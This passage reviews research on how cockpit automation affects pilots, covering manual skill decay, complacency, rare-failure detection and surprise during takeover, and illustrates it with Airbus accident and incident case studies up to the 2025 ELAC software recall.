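Studies that compare pilots with different amounts of recent practice find more loss of hand-flying skill. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested pilots on a demanding manual task in a Boeing 737 simulator, and an examiner rated a significant proportion of them as poor. Recent hand flying affected their performance more than long-term experience did, and it also affected how well they held their airspeed.

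Ebbatson analysed the pilots' control movements as well as the aircraft's path, because a large aircraft's path can hide differences in pilots' handling skill. In a 2010 paper, Ebbatson and colleagues reported that these movements were related to very recent flying experience.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence, although they had rated their own skills highly.

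These studies don't establish whether the type of flying a pilot does makes a difference. Long-haul pilots make fewer flights, and the autopilot does most of the flying on each one. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The researchers picked nearly all the pilots at random, and the airline scheduled the test as part of the pilots' work, so few were volunteers. In the previous 30 days, the captains had averaged 3.4 landings each and the first officers 16.6.

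The captains flew an Airbus A340 simulator and the first officers an A320. Each pilot had to abandon a first approach, then lost the autopilot and flight director and flew a second approach by hand. Licensing standards allowed them to stray from the radio beams that lead to the runway by at most one dot on the display. Seven captains (25.9%) and two first officers (6.7%) exceeded that limit.

If both groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the pass rates alone are weak evidence. The size of the errors is stronger evidence, because the captains' root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large deviations, was more than twice the first officers' both vertically and sideways.

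The groups also differed in ways other than practice. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew aircraft that weighed over four times as much. The captains' last two simulator sessions had focused on operational decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else they examined. Recent practice also mattered more than total flight hours or the time since flight school. Both groups included captains and first officers, so rank can't explain the whole difference. But pilots weren't assigned to long-haul flying at random, so the groups may still have differed in other ways.

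Casner and colleagues reached a milder conclusion partly because they used a looser standard. They counted an error on the approach beams only when the needle reached the end of its scale, typically two dots from the centre, while Haslbeck and colleagues counted any deviation beyond one dot. Even by the looser standard, Casner's 16 pilots made three such errors when they flew the approach on raw data.

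The researchers also asked different questions. Casner and colleagues asked whether pilots could still fly well enough, while Haslbeck and colleagues asked whether pilots with more practice flew better. The two findings are compatible, because the long-haul captains flew less accurately as a group, but 20 of the 27 still stayed within the limits. Hand-eye skills probably fade without practice, but slowly enough that most pilots can still fly a routine approach acceptably.

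### Planning and managing a flight

Evidence on cognitive skills is more consistent, though it comes from small studies. Volz examined flight planning in *Cognitive skill degradation*, and she and Dorneich also published the work in 2020. Students with no flying experience learned to calculate headings, times and fuel with a circular slide rule. They trained until they could answer every question on a practice test, and 46 of them then completed five sessions at two-week intervals.

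One group used the slide rule in every session. A second alternated between the slide rule and an app that did the calculations. A third used the slide rule in the first and last sessions and the app in the three sessions in between. Their average scores with the slide rule were as follows.

| Group | First session | Last session | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule every time | 70% | 50% | −20 |
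| Alternating | 83% | 47% | −36 |
| App in the three middle sessions | 77% | 37% | −40 |

The students who had relied on the app lost significantly more skill than those who always used the slide rule, and they found the final session harder work than the first. The alternating group's single practice session in the middle seems to have helped little, but that group's result did not differ significantly from either of the others.

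All three groups got worse, possibly because the students had only just learned the method and received no feedback after each session. No group took the full eight weeks off, so the experiment can't show whether the app did any harm beyond replacing practice. Experienced pilots may also forget more slowly than these beginners.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Half of the 24 pilots flew an A320 simulator and half flew a Boeing 737 simulator, on a trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles.

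Pilots' skills in collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than their skills in planning, predicting and communicating. Pilots also seemed to forget how the flight management computer and autopilot work together more readily than they forgot the basics of the flight controls and engines. Using automation therefore takes practice too, and a pilot who only practised flying without it could become worse at managing it.

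Twelve of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait. This was unrelated to how long they had been away from flying, so regular flying evidently doesn't keep every skill fresh. The more detailed comparisons are tentative because each group had only eight pilots, split between two aircraft types.

### What hand flying in normal law leaves out

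In Haslbeck and colleagues' study of 57 pilots, the Airbus simulators were probably still in normal law when pilots flew them by hand. The researchers don't mention control laws, but nothing in the scenario they describe would have changed the law. If the simulators were in normal law, the captains made their larger errors while the computers were still steadying the aircraft.

Pilots still have plenty to do in normal law. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose pilots chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport in England by hand. They got slightly too high and switched off the flight director. The pilot flying could not settle the aircraft on the correct path and let the speed fall too far, and the tail struck the runway on landing. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's manual flying as a significant factor. Pilots who regularly fly by hand in normal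 law would practise the skills this approach required.

How much a pilot practises depends on which aids are on and which control law is in force.

| Way of flying an Airbus | Moving the stick | Working out corrections from the instruments | Avoiding a stall without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | No | Only if the pilot checks its work | No |
| By hand with the flight director, normal law | Yes | A little | No |
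| By hand without the flight director, normal law | Yes | Yes | No |
| By hand without the flight director, alternate or direct law | Yes, but the aircraft responds differently | Yes | Yes |

Casner and colleagues thought following a flight director probably wasn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. Turning the flight director off gives the pilot practice at scanning, but not at flying in a degraded control law. In normal law, a pilot who rolls into a gentle turn can centre the stick and the computers will hold the bank. In alternate 2 or direct law, the pilot has to keep making corrections, and in direct law also has to trim the aircraft.

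Hand-eye skills last well when learned thoroughly. An Airbus pilot may have practiced flying in direct law for only a few minutes in a simulator, and skill learned so briefly might not last nearly as long. Experience in conventional aircraft may help, but flying a light aircraft does not teach a pilot how an airliner responds at high altitude.

Losing protection also changes what the pilot has to think about. The pilot has to remember that pulling back too far can now stall the aircraft, and watch the speed and attitude to avoid it. Pilots get little practice at this in normal law.

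None of these studies tested whether hand flying in normal law makes pilots better at flying in alternate or direct law. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some A320 pilots to extra hand flying in normal law, then comparing their performance in direct law with that of pilots who didn't get the extra practice.

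## Why people miss failures that almost never come

Nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' 747 simulator study noticed the instrument failures, but they knew they were in an experiment, and three failures came within about five hours. On an ordinary flight, a pilot has little reason to expect even one. Flying skill doesn't help until the pilot notices that something is wrong.

Psychologists offer three explanations for why people miss rare failures:

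- **Vigilance decrement:** attention declines the longer a watch lasts.
- **Complacency:** people check a machine they trust too seldom.
- **Prevalence effect:** people become less inclined to report something when it is rare, even if they look in the right place.

Each can occur without the others. A pilot can neglect the instruments ten minutes into a flight, and a pilot who checks them constantly can still mistake a faulty reading for a normal one.

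### Hours on watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of their job, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Servicemen spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw this. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. After that their performance changed little.

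Other researchers have since found a similar decline in people who watch for intrusions into computer networks, supervise partly automated trains or monitor industrial processes.

The double jumps in Mackworth's experiment came equally often in every half-hour, so detection can't have declined because they became rarer. Time on watch may explain why a pilot would miss a failure in the sixth hour of a flight but catch the same one in the first. It doesn't explain why pilots would do worse on a more reliable aircraft, because the flight is just as long.

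Mackworth's signals were also brief, so a serviceman who missed one had no later chance to see it. A pilot who overlooks a wrong altitude can check again a minute later, when the reading may still be wrong.

### What people do when they trust the automation

The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. The participants, who were not pilots, steered a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. If the system missed a malfunction, the participant had to correct it.

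Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants the automation always corrected 14 of them (87.5%), and for others it always corrected nine (56.25%). For the rest it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose automation switched caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation stayed constant caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

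In a second experiment, participants only monitored the system. They detected failures very efficiently regardless of the automation's reliability, so people could see the failures when they looked. Boredom is also an unlikely cause of the missed failures, because monitoring alone is duller than monitoring while flying. People with other work probably gave it the attention that the gauges needed.

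This is good evidence that steady automation draws attention away, but it says less about rare failures, because the main comparison is between constant and changing reliability, and even the better automation missed two malfunctions every ten minutes. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 people, again not pilots, in a similar flight simulation. They varied the automation's reliability, gave people either 30 or 60 minutes of training with it, and found that constant high reliability increased complacency.

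Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their participants, also not pilots, faced just one automation failure in a 30-minute session. When they had other tasks to do at the same time, only about half caught it. They were less likely to catch it if it came late in the session than if it came early, so time spent monitoring probably added to the effect of divided attention.

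Two experiments by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, come closest to testing Bainbridge's argument. The participants, probably students, flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers varied how reliable the automation was, up to levels they considered realistic, and also tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored it less well as they gained experience with it and when the displays were harder to interpret.

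In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) also reported that people who trusted automation more, and used it more often, were worse monitors overall. That doesn't prove that trust caused the poor monitoring, because people who miss failures would also see the system as more reliable than it is and trust it more as a result.

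When each person in an experiment faces only one failure, each provides only one yes-or-no result, which makes the detection rate hard to estimate precisely. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Researchers therefore need many participants to measure how much worse people get at catching failures when reliability rises from very high to extremely high, and airline pilots are expensive to recruit.

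In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency affects both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

### Missing what is in plain view

Checking more often helps only if people recognise a failure when they see it. Experiments on visual search suggest that rarity makes recognition harder too.

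Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained none.

In another part of the research, some targets were common and others rare. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. Finding common targets evidently didn't keep people alert to the rare ones. Similarly, a pilot may deal with minor faults regularly and still be unprepared for an unusual one.

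The vigilance decrement can't easily explain these results. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, while a radiologist or airport screener can study an image until ready to move on. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, 27 participants looked for two types of target, one defined by colour and the other by orientation, and missed more of each type when it was the rarer of the two. They were on watch in both conditions, so time on task alone can't explain the difference.

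Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, studied much rarer targets by using data from millions of searches in *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in X-ray images of luggage. Players found about 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only about 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency reduced detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. Frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection between items. This trend must end somewhere, because detection can't fall below zero, so it can't be used to estimate detection of something as rare as a serious flight-control failure. The players were also members of the public using their phones, with nothing at stake if they missed a bomb.

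Rarity could cause these misses in at least two ways. People may give up searching sooner, or they may need stronger evidence before they accept that something is a target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) argued in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* that target frequency affects both. Some misses seem to result from haste, since people who are allowed to correct their last answer can catch their own mistakes.

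People also miss some targets while looking straight at them. Collins and Schmidt (2026) start from this finding in their conference poster, *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*. They note that decades of research on rarity have focused on targets held in long-term memory, and they report that targets held briefly in working memory give different results. A pilot who learned to recognise a failure in training years ago relies on long-term memory, so the older experiments may still be more relevant.

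Cockpit displays also change constantly, unlike a still picture. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes missed rare targets in moving displays to the amount of evidence people need before they respond to an item, rather than to stopping the search too early. If that is right, telling pilots to look for longer might not help much.

### How much evidence should a pilot need?

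Needing more evidence for a rare event can be perfectly rational. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, shows why.

Imagine that a pilot sees a slightly odd reading, which could be a sign of failure or just normal variation. Let p be the probability that there is a failure, before taking the reading into account. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this reading is if there is a failure than if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a failure after seeing the reading are

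L × p ÷ (1 − p).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, the pilot should report a failure when these odds are greater than 1. That happens when

L > (1 − p) ÷ p.

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If p is 0.1, the threshold is 9. If p is 0.001, it is 999.

Suppose the reading is 50 times more likely with a failure than without one. On the less reliable aircraft, it means about an 85% chance of a failure, and the pilot should report it. On the more reliable aircraft, it means only a 5% chance. A pilot who dismisses it there will be right 95% of the time but will miss a failure the other 5%.

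Costs are seldom equal, of course. If C(false alarm) is the cost of a false alarm and C(miss) is the cost of a miss, the threshold becomes

(1 − p) ÷ p × C(false alarm) ÷ C(miss).

The table shows how often an ideal observer would miss a failure under this rule if the evidence varies randomly along a bell curve and a failure shifts the curve by three standard deviations. When p is 0.5 and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the observer misses 7% of failures, which matches the miss rate Wolfe and colleagues found when half the pictures contained a tool.

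| Probability of failure | Threshold, equal costs | Failures missed | Threshold, miss 100 times as costly | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 22% | 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 51% | 0.99 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 79% | 9.99 | 23% |

The observer in this table is equally attentive and skilled in every row. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the share of failures missed still rises from 7% to 79%. So if pilots of more reliable aircraft miss a larger share of failures, they haven't necessarily become worse at their jobs.

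The effect of lacking first-hand experience levels off once failures are rare, but the threshold keeps rising tenfold each time failures become ten times rarer.

The threshold is lower when a miss is more harmful, but it still rises as failures become rarer. Even if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the share of failures the observer misses rises from 0.1% to 23%. To keep the threshold constant, the harm from a miss would have to grow about as fast as failures became rarer, but a stall is just as dangerous whether it happens once a year or once a century.

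False alarms can also be harmful in aviation, as the false stall warning at Denver showed. But a pilot who sees an odd reading can usually take a few seconds to compare it with another instrument before deciding whether to do anything drastic. If an unnecessary comparison is only a ten-thousandth as bad as a missed failure, the threshold for making one is about 0.1 even when p is 0.001, so the pilot should make the comparison unless the reading is strong evidence that everything is normal. The rarity of failures can therefore justify a pilot's reluctance to act on an odd reading, but it seldom justifies not checking a second instrument.

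### Where people depart from the ideal

An ideal observer knows how likely failures are and how serious each kind of mistake would be, and uses both to set the threshold of evidence for deciding that a failure has occurred. A pilot who has never seen a particular failure in 10,000 flights might treat its probability as zero, when it is actually small but not zero. The threshold would then be infinite, and the pilot would not conclude that the failure had occurred, whatever the instruments showed.

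People also don't weigh consequences quite as the formula requires. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when rarer targets had higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. If pilots behave similarly, knowing that a failure could be deadly may only partly make up for its rarity.

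According to *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), people probably try to make about as many misses as false alarms, so they may not be trying to minimise the total harm from their errors. Matching the two works well when half the images contain a target. But if there are only 10 targets in 1,000 images, a person who makes four false alarms and matches them with four misses will miss 40% of the targets. Participants detected more targets when they were given false feedback about how many they had missed.

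In the same model, when p is 0.01, an observer who balances misses against false alarms would miss about 37% of targets, while one who minimises total errors would miss 51%. The volunteers in the first part of Wolfe and colleagues' research missed 30%. By this rough comparison, they were more willing to report a rare target than an observer minimising total errors would be. They would still be far too reluctant if the targets were bombs instead of tools, because missing a bomb is much worse than raising a false alarm.

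Rarity doesn't always lead to more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. That explanation fits the theory, because if a failure shifts the evidence by five standard deviations instead of three, an ideal observer with equal costs misses only about 6% of failures when p is 0.01. Rarity should therefore matter much less for a warning that pilots can't confuse with anything else than for a subtle drift in an instrument reading.

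Sometimes rarity has the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people coloured dots one at a time and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people started to call some purple dots blue. Later work suggests that people who learn whether each answer was right become more reluctant to report rare targets, while those who get no feedback tend to widen the category. Pilots probably fall in between, because they soon find out about a false alarm but may never learn that an odd reading they dismissed was a real fault.

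### When is a miss complacency?

NASA's incident-reporting system once defined complacency as self-satisfaction that leads people to stop watching because of an unjustified assumption that all is well. It is hard to judge after an accident whether the assumption was unjustified, because everyone now knows it was false and can easily conclude that the crew should have known too.

Dekker and Hollnagel's *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) criticised the use of complacency to explain missed failures. An investigator learns that a crew missed a failure, infers that they were complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it. The argument is circular, because the miss is the only evidence for its supposed cause. It also gives no way to show that a crew who missed a failure were not complacent.

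Moray and Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000) points out that even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, because nobody can watch every instrument all the time. To call someone complacent, researchers need to know how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often. In Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 experiment, people missed more failures when reliability was constant, but the detection rates alone can't show that they checked too little. Looking at the gauges more often might have made them steer worse.

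A simple model shows what such a standard could look like. Suppose each check costs k, failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an undetected failure costs c for every hour that it continues. If a person checks every T hours, a failure goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

k ÷ T + λcT ÷ 2,

and it is lowest when

T = √(2k ÷ λc).

In an invented example, an hour of undetected failure is 20,000 times as bad as the effort of one check. The best interval between checks is then 6 minutes if failures occur once in 100 hours, and one hour if they occur once in 10,000 hours. The best interval is only ten times longer when failures are 100 times rarer, but a person who checks that often will take 30 minutes on average to notice a failure instead of three.

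With such a standard, researchers can measure complacency. On the more reliable system, a person who checks every three hours is complacent, and one who checks every hour isn't, even if a failure happens just after a check. The model is too simple for a real cockpit, because some failures become fatal within seconds and pilots can't catch those by checking once an hour. Airlines also set procedures for what pilots must check and when, which gives investigators a more practical standard.

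In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as airspeed, much more than at the displays that show what the automation is doing. They often failed to confirm that the automation had accepted a setting they had just selected, and they often missed changes it made by itself.

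Sometimes the pilots looked at the relevant display but didn't work out what it meant for the flight. More frequent checks would not have prevented those errors. An investigator who knew only that the pilots had missed the change might still have called them complacent.

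## Surprise and changed controls at the moment of takeover

During a takeover, a pilot has to work out what the displays mean while flying the aircraft, which may have just begun to respond differently to the stick.

### Why taking over is harder than flying throughout

A pilot who has flown by hand for ten minutes has learned how much thrust holds the speed and which nose attitude keeps the aircraft level. If the airspeed reading jumps, the pilot can compare it with what the aircraft was doing a moment ago. After a long stretch on autopilot, the pilot has to get this information from the displays, some of which may be wrong.

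The pilot has to notice a change, understand it and act on it almost at once. Suppose an aircraft starts to roll at six degrees per second when the autopilot disconnects. A pilot already flying by hand might correct the roll within a second, at a bank of six degrees. A pilot who needs two seconds to look up, three to understand the display and one to move the stick starts correcting at 36 degrees. Acting before understanding the failure saves time, but it helps only if the action suits that failure.

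The automation may also leave the aircraft in a state the pilot didn't choose. In normal law, the computers trim the aircraft by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators. If the computers stop trimming, the stabiliser stays in its last position, which the pilot may not know.

A change of control law can make a good habit dangerous. Pilots learn in training that they can stall the aircraft once stall protection is gone, but they may have to remember this within seconds, after years of flying in which pulling back on the controls was safe.

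### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex to a sudden stimulus, such as a bang or an alarm. The muscles tense, the eyes blink and the heart speeds up. The reflex passes in about a second, but concentration can take longer to recover.

Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening. It can occur without a loud noise, and it can last until the person finds an explanation that fits. For example, a pilot who finds that the airspeed has dropped unnoticed by 30 knots may be surprised without being startled. A fire bell can startle even a pilot who knew that the instructor was about to ring it.

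In *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) explain how startle and surprise interact. In their model, people interpret events through a frame, which is what they know about a type of situation and what usually happens next. When events stop fitting the frame, people have to find another one, which takes effort and is harder under stress. Startle adds stress just when the pilot most needs to think, so startle and surprise together are worse than surprise alone.

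Greater reliability should affect surprise more than startle, a reflex that depends largely on how sudden and intense the stimulus is. Surprise depends on what pilots expect, and reliable equipment shapes those expectations. The effect may level off, though, because pilots probably start each flight assuming that the autopilot will work, whether it fails once in 1,000 flights or once in 100,000.

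### The same emergency, with and without warning

Two simulator experiments measured how surprise affects trained pilots. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they regularly practised: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's speed near the ground). Each pilot faced each emergency both in the familiar way used in training and in less predictable circumstances, as it might occur on a real flight.

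The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another in the familiar versions, but their responses in the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied greatly. The researchers concluded that the pilots had learned responses by rote, tied to the setting in which they were taught. When pilots know which emergency is coming, they practise the response but not recognising the emergency and choosing what to do.

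*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar test on stalls alone. Twenty airline pilots recovered from one stall they expected and one they didn't. They had significantly more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

In both experiments, the researchers compared each pilot's performance with and without warning, so differences in talent or total experience can't explain the results. Lost skill can't explain them either, because the same pilots performed better when they knew what was coming. This makes the experiments stronger evidence than their small samples might suggest. But the unexpected emergencies in Casner, Geven and Williams's study also came in unfamiliar circumstances, so some of the difficulty may have come from the setting rather than from surprise.

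Pilots in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong, so surprise on an ordinary flight could well be greater. Neither experiment was designed to test what happens when the control law changes at the moment of surprise. That evidence comes from accidents, in which nobody controlled the conditions.

### Qantas 72: a captain who doubted his display

On Qantas flight 72, the autopilot disconnected and the captain took control two minutes before false air data made the aircraft dive. Caution messages started to appear within five seconds of the disconnection. The crew also heard stall and overspeed warnings, which mean opposite things.

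The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, while those on the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those. He tried the second autopilot but disconnected it after 15 seconds because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required it. According to the ATSB, no message required urgent action or indicated a problem with the flight controls. The captain was still uneasy enough to have the first officer called back from a rest break.

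While the second officer was making that call, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately. For about two seconds the aircraft did not respond, and it lost 150 feet. It then responded normally to the stick, and he stopped the descent after the aircraft had lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Sixteen seconds after the dive began, the second officer was telling everyone to sit down and fasten their seat belts.

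The captain had some advantages that other crews lack when they take over. He was already flying by hand and suspected his instruments. The natural reaction to a falling nose was also the right one, and it worked as usual once the false command ended. The dive came from stall protection, so this fault could not have triggered it in alternate or direct law.

### XL Airways 888T: a protection that wasn't there

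Seven weeks later, an Airbus A320 belonging to XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was flying it to check that everything worked. Air traffic controllers refused them the airspace for a proper test flight, so the crew did some of the checks on the way back to the airport.

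Before the flight, maintenance workers rinsed the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. According to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), a summary of BEA's final report, the accident happened mainly because the crew improvised procedures that kept them too busy to notice that the sensors had jammed.

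The readings from the two frozen sensors matched, so the computers rejected the third sensor's reading, which was correct. The computers would therefore not detect an approaching stall, although the aircraft was still in normal law and appeared to have full protection.

The crew then tried the check that depended on those sensors. They set the engines to idle and raised the nose, expecting the computers to step in when the aircraft flew too slowly. Crews normally do this at 10,000 feet or higher, but this crew was at about 3,000 feet. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper about BEA's investigation, describes the crew as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. Someone demonstrating a device assumes that it works instead of being ready for it to fail, as a check requires.

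The airspeed fell from 136 to 99 knots in 35 seconds, and the stall warning sounded. As the aircraft slowed, the computers had moved the stabiliser to a strongly nose-up position. The captain applied full power and pushed the stick forward, which seemed to work at first. But the aircraft had changed to direct law and the computers had stopped trimming, so the stabiliser stayed where it was. Full power from engines mounted below the wings pushed the nose up further, and forward stick was not enough to bring it down. The pilots also needed to turn the trim wheel by hand.

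An instruction to do so appeared on their display, but they probably didn't notice it. The stall warning may also have drowned out the sound that accompanied the change in control law. The nose rose to 57 degrees and the speed fell to about 40 knots. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first stall warning.

The two pilots and the Air New Zealand captain sitting behind them had 14,645 hours on the A320 between them. After that much experience, they would have expected stall protection and automatic trim, but neither was working. Surprise alone, without startle, could account for much of what happened, because the trouble began with a slow loss of speed that they had caused themselves.

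### AirAsia 8501: a familiar fault in an unfamiliar aircraft

The crash of AirAsia flight 8501 began with a recurring fault. The A320 was flying from Surabaya in Indonesia to Singapore on 28 December 2014 with 162 people on board. It had a cracked solder joint in the system that limits how far the rudder can move at high speed. Aviation Today's *AirAsia Flight 8501 Crash Caused by Pilot Error, Rudder Units* (2015) reports that the rudder system had malfunctioned 23 times in the previous year, increasingly often in the last three months.

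Three days before the crash, mechanics had cleared the warning on the ground by pulling and resetting the circuit breakers of the two computers that control the limiter, according to *Turbine Pilot*, a column for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. On the accident flight, the warning appeared four times. After the fourth, the flight recorder captured an electrical power interruption consistent with someone resetting a breaker. Airbus later said that, with few exceptions, crews should not reset breakers in flight.

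Both computers registered faults. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, the aircraft changed to alternate law, and it began to roll left. FLYING's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* reports that nine seconds passed before a pilot used the controls. By then, the aircraft had banked more than 50 degrees.

A startle reflex is too short to explain nine seconds of inaction. More likely, the pilots either weren't watching the flight display, perhaps because they were still dealing with the computers, or saw the roll and couldn't make sense of it, but the recorder data can't show which.

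The first officer rolled the aircraft back towards level, but he also pulled the nose up into a climb that reached 11,000 feet per minute. Normal law would have prevented that pull from stalling the aircraft, but the aircraft was in alternate law and it stalled. The captain tried to lower the nose, but according to AOPA he didn't press the button that would have given his stick sole control. The computers combined the two pilots' inputs, so the captain's push partly cancelled the first officer's pull.

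AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) quotes the official Indonesian report, which describes a prolonged stall "beyond the capability of the flight crew to recover". This could mean either that no crew could have saved the aircraft by then or that this crew didn't know how. Investigators recommended training in recovery from upsets, so they evidently thought better preparation could help, at least earlier. They also asked Airbus to help pilots manage repeated warnings.

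Pilots could have seen this warning many times without facing the situation that followed it in this accident. The accident does not fit neatly with the claim that rare faults are the dangerous ones, because a common fault led to an improvised repair, which then produced a rare situation.

### JetBlue 1230: the autopilot recovers

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

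The aircraft lost about 100 feet, an average descent over that time of 1,200 to 1,500 feet per minute. Airliners often descend that fast without bothering passengers. Of the 124 people on board, eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries because the movement began so abruptly. The crew diverted to Tampa.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue told the FAA ELAC 2 had caused the pitch-down. ELAC 2 is one of the two elevator and aileron computers, which turn commands from the stick or autopilot into movements of those surfaces. According to BEA's notice, the pitch-down probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other. If so, the fault appeared during a handover that is supposed to make a single computer failure harmless.

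On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to replace a recent version of the ELAC software, called L104, with the previous version, L103+. Emergency directives from the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, made this compulsory the same day. Affected aircraft could not carry passengers until airlines had made the change, although they could fly empty to a place where engineers could do the work.

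About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, including about 545 under the FAA's order. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix by 1 December. The work took about two hours for most aircraft, but some needed new hardware.

The regulators acted because of the risk of another event. In the worst case, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, the elevator could move strongly enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The directive keeps the ban on L104 and allows later ELAC versions that Airbus has approved.

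### Solar radiation or a cosmic ray

In its recall announcement, Airbus (2025) wrote that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls need. A single energetic particle can corrupt data by striking a memory cell and changing a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset.

The Sun was fairly quiet at the time, which weakens the solar explanation. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, says that no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* reports that researchers at the University of Surrey called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at Surrey, also favours a cosmic ray, according to *Struck by a cosmic ray*.

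A powerful solar storm arrived on 11 November, 12 days after the JetBlue flight, so it can't have caused the pitch-down, but it may have influenced later accounts of the incident. The University of Surrey team used a model to estimate that radiation at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times the normal level during the storm.

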